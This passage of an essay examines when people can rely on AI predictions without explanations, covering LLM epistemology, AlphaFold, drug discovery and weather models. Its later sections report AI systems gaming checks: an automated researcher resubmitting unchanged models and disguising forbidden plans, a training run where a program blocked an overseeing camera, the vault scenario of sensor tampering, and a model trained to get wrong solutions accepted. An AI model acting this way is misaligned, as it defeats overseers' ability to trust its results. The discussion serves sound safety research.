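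Critics doubt that language models are the right kind of source. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that they complete patterns and are not agents that can know things. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that the outputs lack literal meaning because the models lack the necessary intentions. But they accept that people can still gain knowledge from these outputs. A reliabilist can agree, since people learn the temperature from a thermometer that has no beliefs or intentions. Schmidt and Blatt, who also doubt that present language models have beliefs, say that the whole process by which the user comes to believe something must be reliable.

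*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) objects to reliabilism itself. It argues that reliability alone cannot explain how human knowledge accumulates, which requires people who can reflect on the reasons for their beliefs. Durán and Formanek's version of reliabilism partly meets this objection because it requires reasons to trust the process. But those are reasons to trust a source, and someone with only these reasons cannot tell which part of a claim to revise when the claim conflicts with something else they know.

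Pritchard has a different objection. He grants that generative AI is generally reliable, but argues that knowledge also requires safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. A lottery ticket holder can be almost certain of losing, but cannot know it from the odds alone, because only a few balls would have to fall differently for the ticket to win. They can know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper. Pritchard thinks language models are unsafe because they can easily make up facts and sources, however often they are right. On his view, a person does not gain knowledge by simply trusting a model, but can gain it with the model's help by checking the answer.

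He supports the distinction with the example of a parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time but nearly fails on every jump. Few people would use it, but a failure rate of 1 in 100 is enough to explain why. Suppose one parachute nearly fails every time but fails completely only once in ten million jumps, while another opens smoothly but fails once in a thousand. If those rates were sure to continue, a sensible jumper would choose the first. The near-failures matter because they give reason to doubt that the rate will continue, for instance in colder or wetter weather.

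Safety may still be necessary for knowledge, as the lottery suggests. But Pritchard's point about fragility is most useful to someone deciding whether to act as a warning about the model's track record. If small changes in wording or circumstances can turn a model's right answer into a wrong one, its success on one set of questions is weaker evidence about how it will do on the next.

Whether a language model is reliable is also too broad a question. The same model may translate a menu well and invent the title of a legal case, and its general score averages over both. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) therefore examines what supports relying on a particular recommendation. It proposes a "reliance certificate" based on the model's behaviour, and notes that the same recommendation may fall into different categories with different models. This is a certificate in a much weaker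 sense than Cole's factors, because it gives evidence about how far to rely on an answer but does not let the recipient confirm that the answer is right.

Computational reliabilism can thus apply to language models, but only for uses narrow enough to test. A company might reasonably rely on a model to sort customers' letters after checking how it sorted thousands of similar letters, with the same instructions and the same kind of user. That record would not justify relying on the model's legal advice. If the developer replaces the model with a new version, the company has to test again, unless it has good reason to think the change doesn't affect how the model sorts letters.

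## Scientific predictions without explanation

Scientists usually want to know why an answer is right, but they have long used predictions that nobody could explain. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, and his laws predicted their positions accurately. In Patel's interview *Terence Tao*, Tao points out that Kepler had no explanation for these laws, and that one came only with Isaac Newton's theory of gravity. A worse theory can also make more accurate predictions. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the solar system, but his circular orbits fitted the observations less well than Ptolemy's older, Earth-centred system.

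In many sciences, machine-learning models now make predictions without explaining them. How far science may rely on such a model when it predicts well depends largely on how people use the predictions.

### Breiman's two cultures and Cox's reply

Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described two cultures among statisticians. Those in the first, which he thought included 98 per cent of them, assume that a certain kind of formula, plus random noise, produced the data, then estimate the numbers in the formula and interpret them. Those in the second treat the process that produced the data as unknown, look for any procedure that predicts well, and judge it by its accuracy on held-back data.

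Breiman favoured the second culture. He argued that conclusions drawn from a formula are about the formula's mechanism, which may not be nature's. One of his examples used data on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 measurements for each. Guessing that everyone survives is wrong for 20.6 per cent of them. Logistic regression, a standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes, was wrong 17.4 per cent of the time and ranked measurements 7 and 11 as the most important. With only those two, its error rate rose to 22.9 per cent, worse than guessing. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many automatically built decision trees by majority vote, was wrong 12.3 per cent of the time. It ranked measurements 12 and 17 as the most important, and either one alone gave an error rate of 14.3 per cent.

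The forest, the less readable model, therefore gave better information about which measurements mattered. But measurements 12 and 17 are closely correlated, so either can replace the other, and the forest does not show whether changing one of them would save a patient.

The British statistician David Cox, whose reply appeared with Breiman's paper, accepted that a purely empirical method can be better for some tasks, such as real-time flood forecasting. But he noted that people often want predictions for conditions quite different from those in the data. They might ask, for example, how many fewer Americans would get cancer each year if doctors used 10 per cent fewer X-rays, when the available records come from a country that has not made this change. Cox thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

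He distinguishes three uses of a model. People interpolate when they apply it to cases like those in the data, and extrapolate when they apply it to cases outside that range. They intervene when they act on a prediction in a way that changes how the outcomes come about. A record of successful predictions mainly supports using the model to interpolate.

### Protein structures and how proteins fold

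A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, a neural network from DeepMind, predicts the shape from the protein's amino acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports its results in CASP14, a blind test in 2020 on structures that laboratories had recently solved but not yet made public. AlphaFold's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. The network also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is, and on 10,795 protein chains these estimates matched the real accuracy fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76.

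The test did not cover how a protein reaches its shape. Some proteins fold in a single step, while others pass through an intermediate shape. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, collected 170 proteins whose folding other researchers had measured. They treated the successive structures that prediction programs produce on the way to an answer as folding paths. The best of seven programs sorted the proteins into the two kinds with about 62 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A rule that used only the length of the chain reached 66 per cent. AlphaFold, for which they had only one path per protein, reached 61 per cent.

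DeepMind set out to predict the final structure, so this is not a failure at that task. But it shows that even very accurate predictions of where a process ends are weak evidence about how it gets there. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* makes a similar distinction. It considers the basic problem of getting a protein's shape from its sequence solved for most proteins, and dismisses as semantics the objection that a solution implies understanding. But it treats as unsolved how a protein reaches its shape and how it responds to changing conditions and partners.

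AlphaFold is also less reliable for proteins that do not settle into one shape. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) studied proteins that switch between two shapes. Across more than 280,000 predictions, several versions of AlphaFold together succeeded for only 35 per cent of the switching proteins that were probably in the training data, and some of those successes came from memorised structures.

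*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* tested programs that predict the structure of a protein and a small molecule together. The researchers altered the pocket where the molecule attaches to the protein so that the molecule should no longer bind there, but the programs tended to leave it in place. This matters to drug designers, who need to know what a chemical change will do.

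Researchers have begun to learn how such networks reach their answers. *Two Stages of Folding* (2026) compares three folding programs. The researchers transferred internal values between runs to find which ones determine whether a stretch of protein becomes a helix or a hairpin. In all three programs, an early stage determines this from the sequence, and a later stage refines the relations between pairs of amino acids. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) breaks the main part of one of these programs, ESMFold, into named concepts and traces the links between them. Known biochemistry supports about 73 per cent of the links. The rest may be mistakes, or they may include undiscovered biochemistry. These studies describe how a program arrives at a shape, and a real protein may reach it by a different process.

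### Antibiotics found by a network

In 2020 Jonathan Stokes and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a search for antibiotics. They tested 2,335 compounds on the bacterium *E. coli* and used the results to train a neural network to predict from a compound's structure whether it would stop the bacteria growing. They then ran the network on about 6,000 compounds that others had investigated as drugs. In the laboratory, 51 of the 99 compounds it ranked highest stopped growth, compared with only two of the 63 it ranked lowest.

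One of the 51 was a compound that other researchers had studied as a treatment for diabetes. The team named it halicin. It looks chemically unlike conventional antibiotics, and it worked against two dangerous kinds of bacteria in infected mice.

The network's prediction came with no explanation. The team ran experiments to learn how halicin works and found evidence that it disrupts the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane, which helps power the cell. They could have run the same experiments if they had found halicin by luck. Their evidence that halicin kills bacteria didn't depend on the network either, because they had tested it directly.

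In 2023 Felix Wong and colleagues, some of whom had worked on halicin, traced a network's predictions to parts of molecules. They tested about 39,000 compounds on *Staphylococcus aureus* and used the results to screen about 12 million more by computer. For promising compounds, a search program removed atoms and bonds step by step, looking for a small fragment that the network still rated highly. Compounds that shared one such fragment belonged to a new class of antibiotics, and one of them worked against drug-resistant *S. aureus* in mice.

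If chemists know which fragment of a molecule the network's prediction depends on, they can keep that fragment, change the rest and test whether the new compound still works. This gives them some of what an explanation would, but it does not show them how the fragment harms a bacterium.

### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasts get a much larger test, because anyone can compare them with the weather that follows. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a machine-learning model called AIFS alongside its physics-based model since February 2025. The physics-based model solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. AIFS uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict its state six hours ahead, then repeats this step to forecast further ahead. It was trained on decades of past weather.

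Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, an earlier model that works in a similar way, on weather data up to 2017 and tested it on data from 2018. GraphCast's forecasts for up to ten days ahead beat the centre's physics-based ones on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. Each measure covered one quantity, such as temperature, at a particular height and number of days ahead.

Scientists know the physics of the atmosphere well, so here the unexplained part is the network's procedure. The models also still depend on physics, because their training data, and usually their starting conditions, come from combining observations with a physics-based model.

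In a study published in 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested how another such model, FourCastNet, extrapolates. They removed all tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5 from its training data, and the retrained model could not accurately forecast category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from just one ocean basin, the model had some success with strong storms there, apparently because it had learned from those in other basins. Without the experiment, it would have been hard to know that the model extrapolates better to storms in a new place than to storms of a new strength.

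### The pneumonia model

Accurate predictions can also rest on a pattern that makes them dangerous to use. In the 1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues described the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The best model, a neural network, had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

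Another program, which produced readable rules from the same data, found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked very well. The researchers feared that the network had learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody had noticed, so they decided against using it on patients.

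Suppose that 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die when they get intensive care and 20 per cent would die without it, while 11 per cent of other patients die. A model that gives the asthmatic patients a risk of 5 per cent is right as long as hospitals keep treating them the same way. If a hospital sends them home because of that low figure, their risk rises to 20 per cent. Tests on held-back records cannot reveal this danger, because the asthmatic patients in those records also got intensive care.

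In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, Judea Pearl (2020) distinguishes models that describe data from causal models, which represent the process that generated the data. The asthma rule described the data correctly, but a causal model would have had to include the intensive care.

In a 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to build a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from some pairs of features. It scored 0.857, slightly above a random forest's 0.846, so making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy. A doctor can inspect the contribution from asthma and remove it, but has to know how hospitals treat asthmatic patients to recognise that it is misleading.

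### Orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied planetary motion, which already has a known explanation. They simulated solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict each planet's next position. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers and was trained on 10 million sequences of positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

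They then tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, which gives the force between two bodies as

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They gave the network 1 per cent of the true forces on planets in our solar system, trained it further on these and asked for the rest. Its answers were poor. Next they trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance at all. For comparison, they gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

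The result matters because a network trained to predict positions does not need to represent forces. With Newton's law, we can answer questions that we cannot answer from orbits alone. For instance, if the Sun's mass doubled, a planet would have to move about 1.41 times as fast to keep to the same circular orbit. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaved as if it had learned a collection of rules of thumb, each suited to a particular task.

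Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the failure was partly due to the network's design. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels, so at first it had no information that neighbouring labels meant neighbouring places. They replaced the labels with ordinary numbers and added noise in training so that small errors would not build up. The new network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted its input to the most recent positions, it came to represent Newton's forces.

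This is good evidence that transformers can learn a physical law from data. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for. They note that in Newtonian mechanics the next position depends only on the last two if the time step is short enough, which gave them the idea of limiting what the network could see. They fairly describe such restrictions as simple and general, but researchers studying an unexplained phenomenon would not know which restriction was right, or when the network had found the law.

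### Sullivan on the link between model and world

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding is "link uncertainty", or doubt about how a model connects to the thing it is supposed to represent, rather than the opacity that many people would blame for these failures. Scientists can reduce link uncertainty with evidence about the world and do not need every detail of how the model works. One of her examples is a program that predicts disorders such as schizophrenia and severe diabetes more accurately than its rivals but is more opaque.

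The asthma rule supports her view, because it was fully transparent but still misled people, who couldn't tell from the rule itself how the pattern had come about. Her view also fits AlphaFold, which is strongly linked to the final structures of proteins but only weakly to how they fold, although the network is equally opaque in both cases.

Critics reply that this works only for a modest kind of understanding. An opaque program may show that medical records contain signs of future diabetes, but to explain why a particular patient is likely to develop it, a doctor has to know which signs the program used. It is also hard to gather evidence that a model relies on the right features without knowing which features it uses. Sullivan accepts part of this objection, holding that the general features a model relies on matter. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*,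 she adds that when mistakes would do more harm, people need stronger tests of the model against the world and more transparency about how it works.

Sullivan compares machine-learning models to the simplified "toy" models that scientists use to show how something could happen. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without giving the mechanism behind it, as Kepler's ellipses do. Jensen's view seems to fit the orbit network better, because a toy model contains a mechanism that people can examine, while the network described where planets go without offering even a possible explanation of why.

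### Duede on suggestions and findings

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) argues that a network's opacity does no harm if scientists use the network only to suggest hypotheses and then justify these by other means. Philosophers call the stage of suggesting hypotheses the context of discovery and the stage of justifying them the context of justification.

One of his cases comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and its signature, a whole number that comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, where chance would give 25. Three of the measurements contributed most to its success. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the knot's slope, and guessed a formula. After finding exceptions, they corrected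 it and proved that for some constant c, every hyperbolic knot K satisfies

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) / inj(K)³

where σ is the signature, and vol and inj are two geometric measurements. The proof does not mention the network, so someone who distrusts neural networks has no less reason to accept the theorem.

Duede's other case concerns aftershocks. The existing theory predicted where they would occur with an AUC of 0.583, and a neural network reached 0.85. Geophysicists compared the network's maps with known physical quantities and found three measures of stress that accounted for nearly all the variation in its predictions. Duede holds that these quantities can now improve the theory, which geophysicists will judge by their usual standards.

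Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed in 2019 that a formula with two adjustable numbers predicts aftershocks as well as the network, which had more than 13,000. Scientists who stop looking once they have an accurate network can therefore miss a much simpler account of the same data. This doesn't refute Duede, since the network may still have directed scientists to the right quantities.

Duede regards protein structure prediction as a different case, because there the output is the finding. He thinks accuracy on test data is typically not enough to justify a claim by the standards of most sciences. Defenders of computational reliabilism would reply that blind tests can provide the justification. This reply is persuasive for AlphaFold when the protein resembles those in the tests and the network's confidence score is high. It is weaker for an altered protein, especially since *Adversarial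 Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports that the confidence scores can fail for deliberately mutated sequences.

Duede's division also leaves out the hypotheses that a network never suggests. Laboratories rarely test compounds that a program ranks low, so they rarely learn what it missed. Stokes and colleagues did test 63 such compounds and found that only two worked.

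### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett worry that scientists will overlook such gaps and enter a period in which they "produce more but understand less". In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), they describe three illusions. Scientists may think they understand something more deeply than they do because a tool predicts it well. They may think they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those their tools can test. And they may think a tool is objective, although it reflects the choices of its makers and the data they used.

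They base the first illusion partly on research like Frank Keil's helicopter experiments. Such experiments make it likely that scientists are vulnerable too, but do not show how often scientists make this mistake with AI. Some structural biologists avoided it. Within about a year of AlphaFold's publication, Outeiral and colleagues had distinguished predicting structures from explaining folding and tested the difference.

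The second illusion is harder to correct because it affects which questions people ask, and tests of AlphaFold's accuracy would not reveal the questions they neglect. Developers could train AlphaFold on around 100,000 known structures, whereas Outeiral and colleagues could assemble folding measurements for only 170 proteins. If researchers and funders prefer problems with plenty of data, they may neglect the question of how proteins fold, even if nobody has decided that it is unimportant.

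### When a prediction is enough

A well-tested prediction is enough without an explanation when the new case resembles the tested ones and acting on the prediction does not change the outcome. A forecast of tomorrow's weather usually meets both conditions, since carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. A prediction is also enough for choosing what to test next, provided that the tests are affordable and do not depend on the model. The researchers who discovered halicin needed only their network's predictions to choose which compounds to test.

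People need evidence about what an intervention will do before they make it, and either an explanation or a trial can provide that evidence. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and a clinical trial could show that an antibiotic cures an infection even if its mechanism remained unknown. It would therefore be wrong to insist on an explanation before every intervention.

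A trial still covers only certain patients and doses, and sometimes nobody can run one. The pneumonia researchers could not ethically have sent asthmatic patients home to find out how many would die. A country deciding whether to cut X-rays cannot first make the cut and wait decades for the cancer figures. In such cases people need some account of how the process works to connect what they have observed with the action they are considering. That account may be wrong, as Breiman warned, but people can test its parts separately. For example, they can measure how much radiation an X-ray delivers and study cancer rates among people who received known doses. A model that only predicts next year's cancer figures from last year's has no such parts to test.

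## Whether oversight of AI discoveries can rest on checking alone

People who oversee AI systems would save a great deal of work if they could do without such accounts and simply check each result. The argument that they can has three premises:

1. People can specify exactly the property that matters to them.
2. A sound checker, meaning one that never accepts a result without that property, has accepted the result.
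3. People use the result only for what the checker confirmed.

If all three premises are true, the result will do what people want, and nobody needs to understand why. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. How well the premises hold depends on the kind of discovery.

### A theorem, a program and a drug

The Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem satisfies the premises about as well as any discovery can. Its statement is short, a formally verified checker accepted the proof, and a mathematician who uses the theorem in another proof relies only on the statement. Even in mathematics, though, people who rely on checking alone still have to understand the statement, if not the proof, because a valid proof of the wrong statement would mislead them.

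Exact specifications are harder to write for programs. Suppose an AI system writes a program for sorting numbers and proves that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would also meet that specification. Requiring the output to contain exactly the numbers in the input fixes this, but few programs can be specified so simply. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider an AI system that translates programs between programming languages. They would require the new program to behave like the old one and to lack certain kinds of security weakness. They note that equivalence can be complicated to define when the two programs have very different structures. The list of weaknesses also includes only those that somebody thought of.

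Even when the specification is complete, a program's proof rarely covers everything people use the program for, because the proof is about code and users need a machine that works. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. For example, a program that repeatedly reads one part of a memory chip can change digits stored next to it. A critic quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the paper's co-authors, similarly points out that the engineers of the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars had a guarantee about its software but not about the landing.

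Nobody can specify exactly what "safe" means for a drug, because that depends on who takes it, for how long and with what other medicines, and on how much harm is worth accepting for how much benefit. Regulators can substitute an exact condition, such as that fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients like those in the trial suffer liver failure within a year. But they have no sound checker for that condition, since a trial only samples patients, and by the 3/n rule even 3,000 patients without a case would barely support the claim. Doctors will also prescribe the drug to people unlike those in the trial. These problems are manageable because doctors can watch for harm after approval and regulators can withdraw the drug.

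### Training methods found by an AI

An AI system can also discover methods for training other AI systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8, acting as an automated researcher, the task of reducing ten alignment failures, or ways an AI system departs from what people want of it. These include deception, revealing private information, complying with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, which means giving up the truth to agree with a user.

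For each failure, five copies of the researcher worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy searched the literature, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor and sent it to a separate program for scoring. A monitor, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code beforehand and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

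Chen and colleagues scored each failure on three to five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. For each benchmark, they measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the share of the gap closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean, which for two benchmarks is the square root of the product. Closing half the gap on both gives 0.5, but closing 90 per cent on one and 10 per cent on the other gives only 0.3, and no progress on one of them gives zero. The researcher therefore could not succeed by improving the model on a single benchmark. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

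Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the researcher had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and appeared in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

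On deception, the automated researcher closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap, while proposals from six experienced human researchers closed an average of 20 per cent. The comparison is biased towards the machine because its figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck, whereas the humans had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score.

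Another monitor looked for cheating and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 cases the researcher had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others it had imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these became a reported method. But the monitor could read the researcher's written reasoning, which often revealed the cheating, and Anthropic warns that the reasoning of future models might not.

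The study is good evidence that the methods improve benchmark scores, but the benchmarks measure only a substitute for what matters, which is how a model behaves when people rely on it. Chen and colleagues list several problems the benchmarks could miss. A failure may be so new or rare that nobody has written a benchmark for it. The training may have damaged abilities they did not test, and later training on other tasks may undo the improvement. Some failures may also appear only when a system works on its own for days.

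In a further experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, chose training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, it closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Both figures come from Petri, but Sonnet 5 chose the data to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner say that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper refers more cautiously to benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance. The caution is justified because people chose the benchmarks, and AI models graded some of the answers.

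Chen and colleagues picked these failures partly because they are easy to measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute worry about research that is hard to measure, such as judging whether good test results mean that a more capable model is safe to release. They do not assume that the AI doing the research is trying to sabotage anything. If people train it by rewarding research they approve of, it will learn to avoid the mistakes they notice and may keep making the ones they miss. The remaining errors will then be those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

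Bowkis and colleagues also imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe but share an unrecognised assumption. If each paper would miss a real danger half the time and their errors were independent, all ten would miss it about one time in 1,000. But if the shared assumption has a one in ten chance of being false, and all ten papers miss the danger when it is, they will all miss it at least one time in ten.

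In most fields, later results expose such mistakes, as when a drug harms patients after approval. Bowkis and colleagues fear that with a very capable AI system, people might discover the mistake only after releasing it, when the harm could be catastrophic. Their worry applies to future systems, since people can easily withdraw the small models in the Chen study. But it is a reason to rely more cautiously on checks for training methods than for drugs, even though training methods are quicker and cheaper to test.

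### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment to show how a plan could pass every available test and still be bad. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras, sensors and machinery. It predicts what the camera would show after each of many sequences of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video people rate highest. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. Suppose one of these leads to a video of the diamond safe on its pedestal, and the readings from every other sensor are consistent with it. The plan may have stopped a thief, or it may have replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera.

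The check in this example confirms only that the sensors will show a diamond, whereas the owner wants to keep the diamond. Christiano and colleagues think adding more sensors is sensible, but a plan that fools every sensor will still score as well as one that protects the diamond. They do not want safety to depend on people always having more sensors than a powerful system can fool.

However, the owner doesn't need to understand a bad plan to reject it. A true answer to "Is the diamond still there?" would be enough. The system presumably has this information, because it could hardly predict what a tampered camera will show without taking the tampering into account. The difficulty is training it to answer honestly.

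The owner could train it on simple cases where people know what happened. A system that reports what it has worked out about the diamond will answer all of these correctly, but so will a system that reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and people cannot label those cases correctly for training.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways round this. One person could tamper with the vault in a way that fools other people, and then supply the correct labels. AI assistants could also teach people the science behind more complicated plans. Even with this help, the system might exploit facts that people had not learned. Teaching people may also require far more resources than making predictions. Christiano and colleagues think a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does could plausibly be much more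 expensive to train than a more powerful AlphaFold.

In 2021 they hoped to make significant progress on this problem within a year. In 2026 Chen and colleagues still gave it as an example of an alignment task that is hard to supervise.

The vault is a deliberately extreme case. It shows that good readings can accompany a bad outcome, but not how often this happens. In a milder case, the pneumonia model's accurate predictions would have made it seem safe to send asthmatic patients home.

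### Proofs about the physical world

Some researchers want to strengthen checking by specifying outcomes in the world, not just readings. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that people can require even inscrutable AI systems to prove that their recommended actions are safe. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or that the chance of a violation is below some limit. In the vault example, the specification would apply to the diamond itself rather than its picture.

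Dalrymple and colleagues say that humans need to understand only the verifier, which can be a few hundred lines of code, and not the AI system or the proof. People must also be able to trust the world model, they add, and ideally it should be understandable. Their proposal therefore moves the need for understanding from the machine's plan to the description of the world.

That is a gain when the description is simple or covers many plans. One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers can understand such a machine and list the forbidden sequences. Harm is much harder to specify for a system that gives people advice, because the specification would require a very detailed model of the world, and people disagree about borderline cases.

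Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the proposal only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world. He would prefer researchers to spend the time identifying the specific threats that worry them. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, adds that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a system is safe, because errors in its observations, memory or actions can also lead to unsafe decisions.

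*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a model can be correct without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature is 20 or 49, and that prediction may be all the proof needs. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a cautious backup system if they disagree. This is a good answer for an engine that may overheat, but a weaker one for the vault, where the measurements would look right even if the diamond were gone.

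Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee covering n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37 per cent when ε is 1 in 1,000, and 99.9 per cent when ε is one in a million. The proof does not establish ε. People have to estimate it from their experience of the world, so the reliability of the guarantee depends on the evidence for the model.

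Dalrymple and colleagues defend the approach by arguing that if an AI system can reliably carry out dangerous plans, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. That may be true, but people also need to be able to read the model, and the system in the vault already has an accurate predictor that nobody can read. Their more persuasive reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a written model at least lets people see them.

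Young makes a more theoretical objection in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits. He shows that even a simplified form of self-verification is NP-complete, which means roughly that no known method solves every case quickly. But the problem that SAT solvers work on is NP-complete too, and Heule's solver settled some enormous cases of it. Engineers can also choose designs that are easy to verify, so the result does not rule out proofs for particular systems.

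Progress has been greatest where specifications are easiest to write. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research area, but says that verifiable models of how AI systems affect their environment "remain challenging to construct". The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when his paper appeared, funds a programme on guaranteed safety called Safeguarded AI. In November 2025 the agency said that it had stopped selecting a team for one part of the programme and was widening another from the control of physical systems to a general mathematical toolkit (ARIA, 2025). In May 2026 it announced a sharper focus on such tools and on cybersecurity. The programme has therefore moved towards software, though ARIA attributes the change to rapid advances in AI, not to any failure to model the physical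 world.

### Rewarding work that people can follow

Other researchers try to train AI systems to produce work that people can understand. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who later worked on the Chen study, and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a weaker model could check. They trained it to write correct solutions that the weaker model would accept and, in a separate role, to get wrong solutions accepted. The weaker model learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

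As training went on, people working under time pressure became better at judging the solutions from the honest role. Training for correct answers alone improved the model's accuracy about twice as much as training for easily checked solutions, but it made the solutions harder for people to check.

People also became worse at judging the solutions from the deceptive role, which supports a strong objection to demanding explanations. An AI system that learns to satisfy readers may learn to write persuasive explanations of false results. Kirchner and his colleagues could prevent this in the honest role because they had the correct answers to the training problems, which overseers of new research lack. A convincing false explanation could leave these overseers worse off than no explanation, since they might stop looking for mistakes.

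In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed MONA, a training method that rewards steps an overseer can endorse in advance. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step earns credit if it leads to a reward later, even if nobody can see why it helped. Under MONA, a step earns credit only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be.

One of their experiments is like a small version of the vault. A program earns a reward for each box it pushes into a hole on a grid, but its designers want it to push in only one, and a camera is meant to stop it after that. With ordinary training, the program learned to block the camera with a box and then push in more. With MONA it did not, because blocking the camera earned no immediate reward and the overseer saw no good reason for it.

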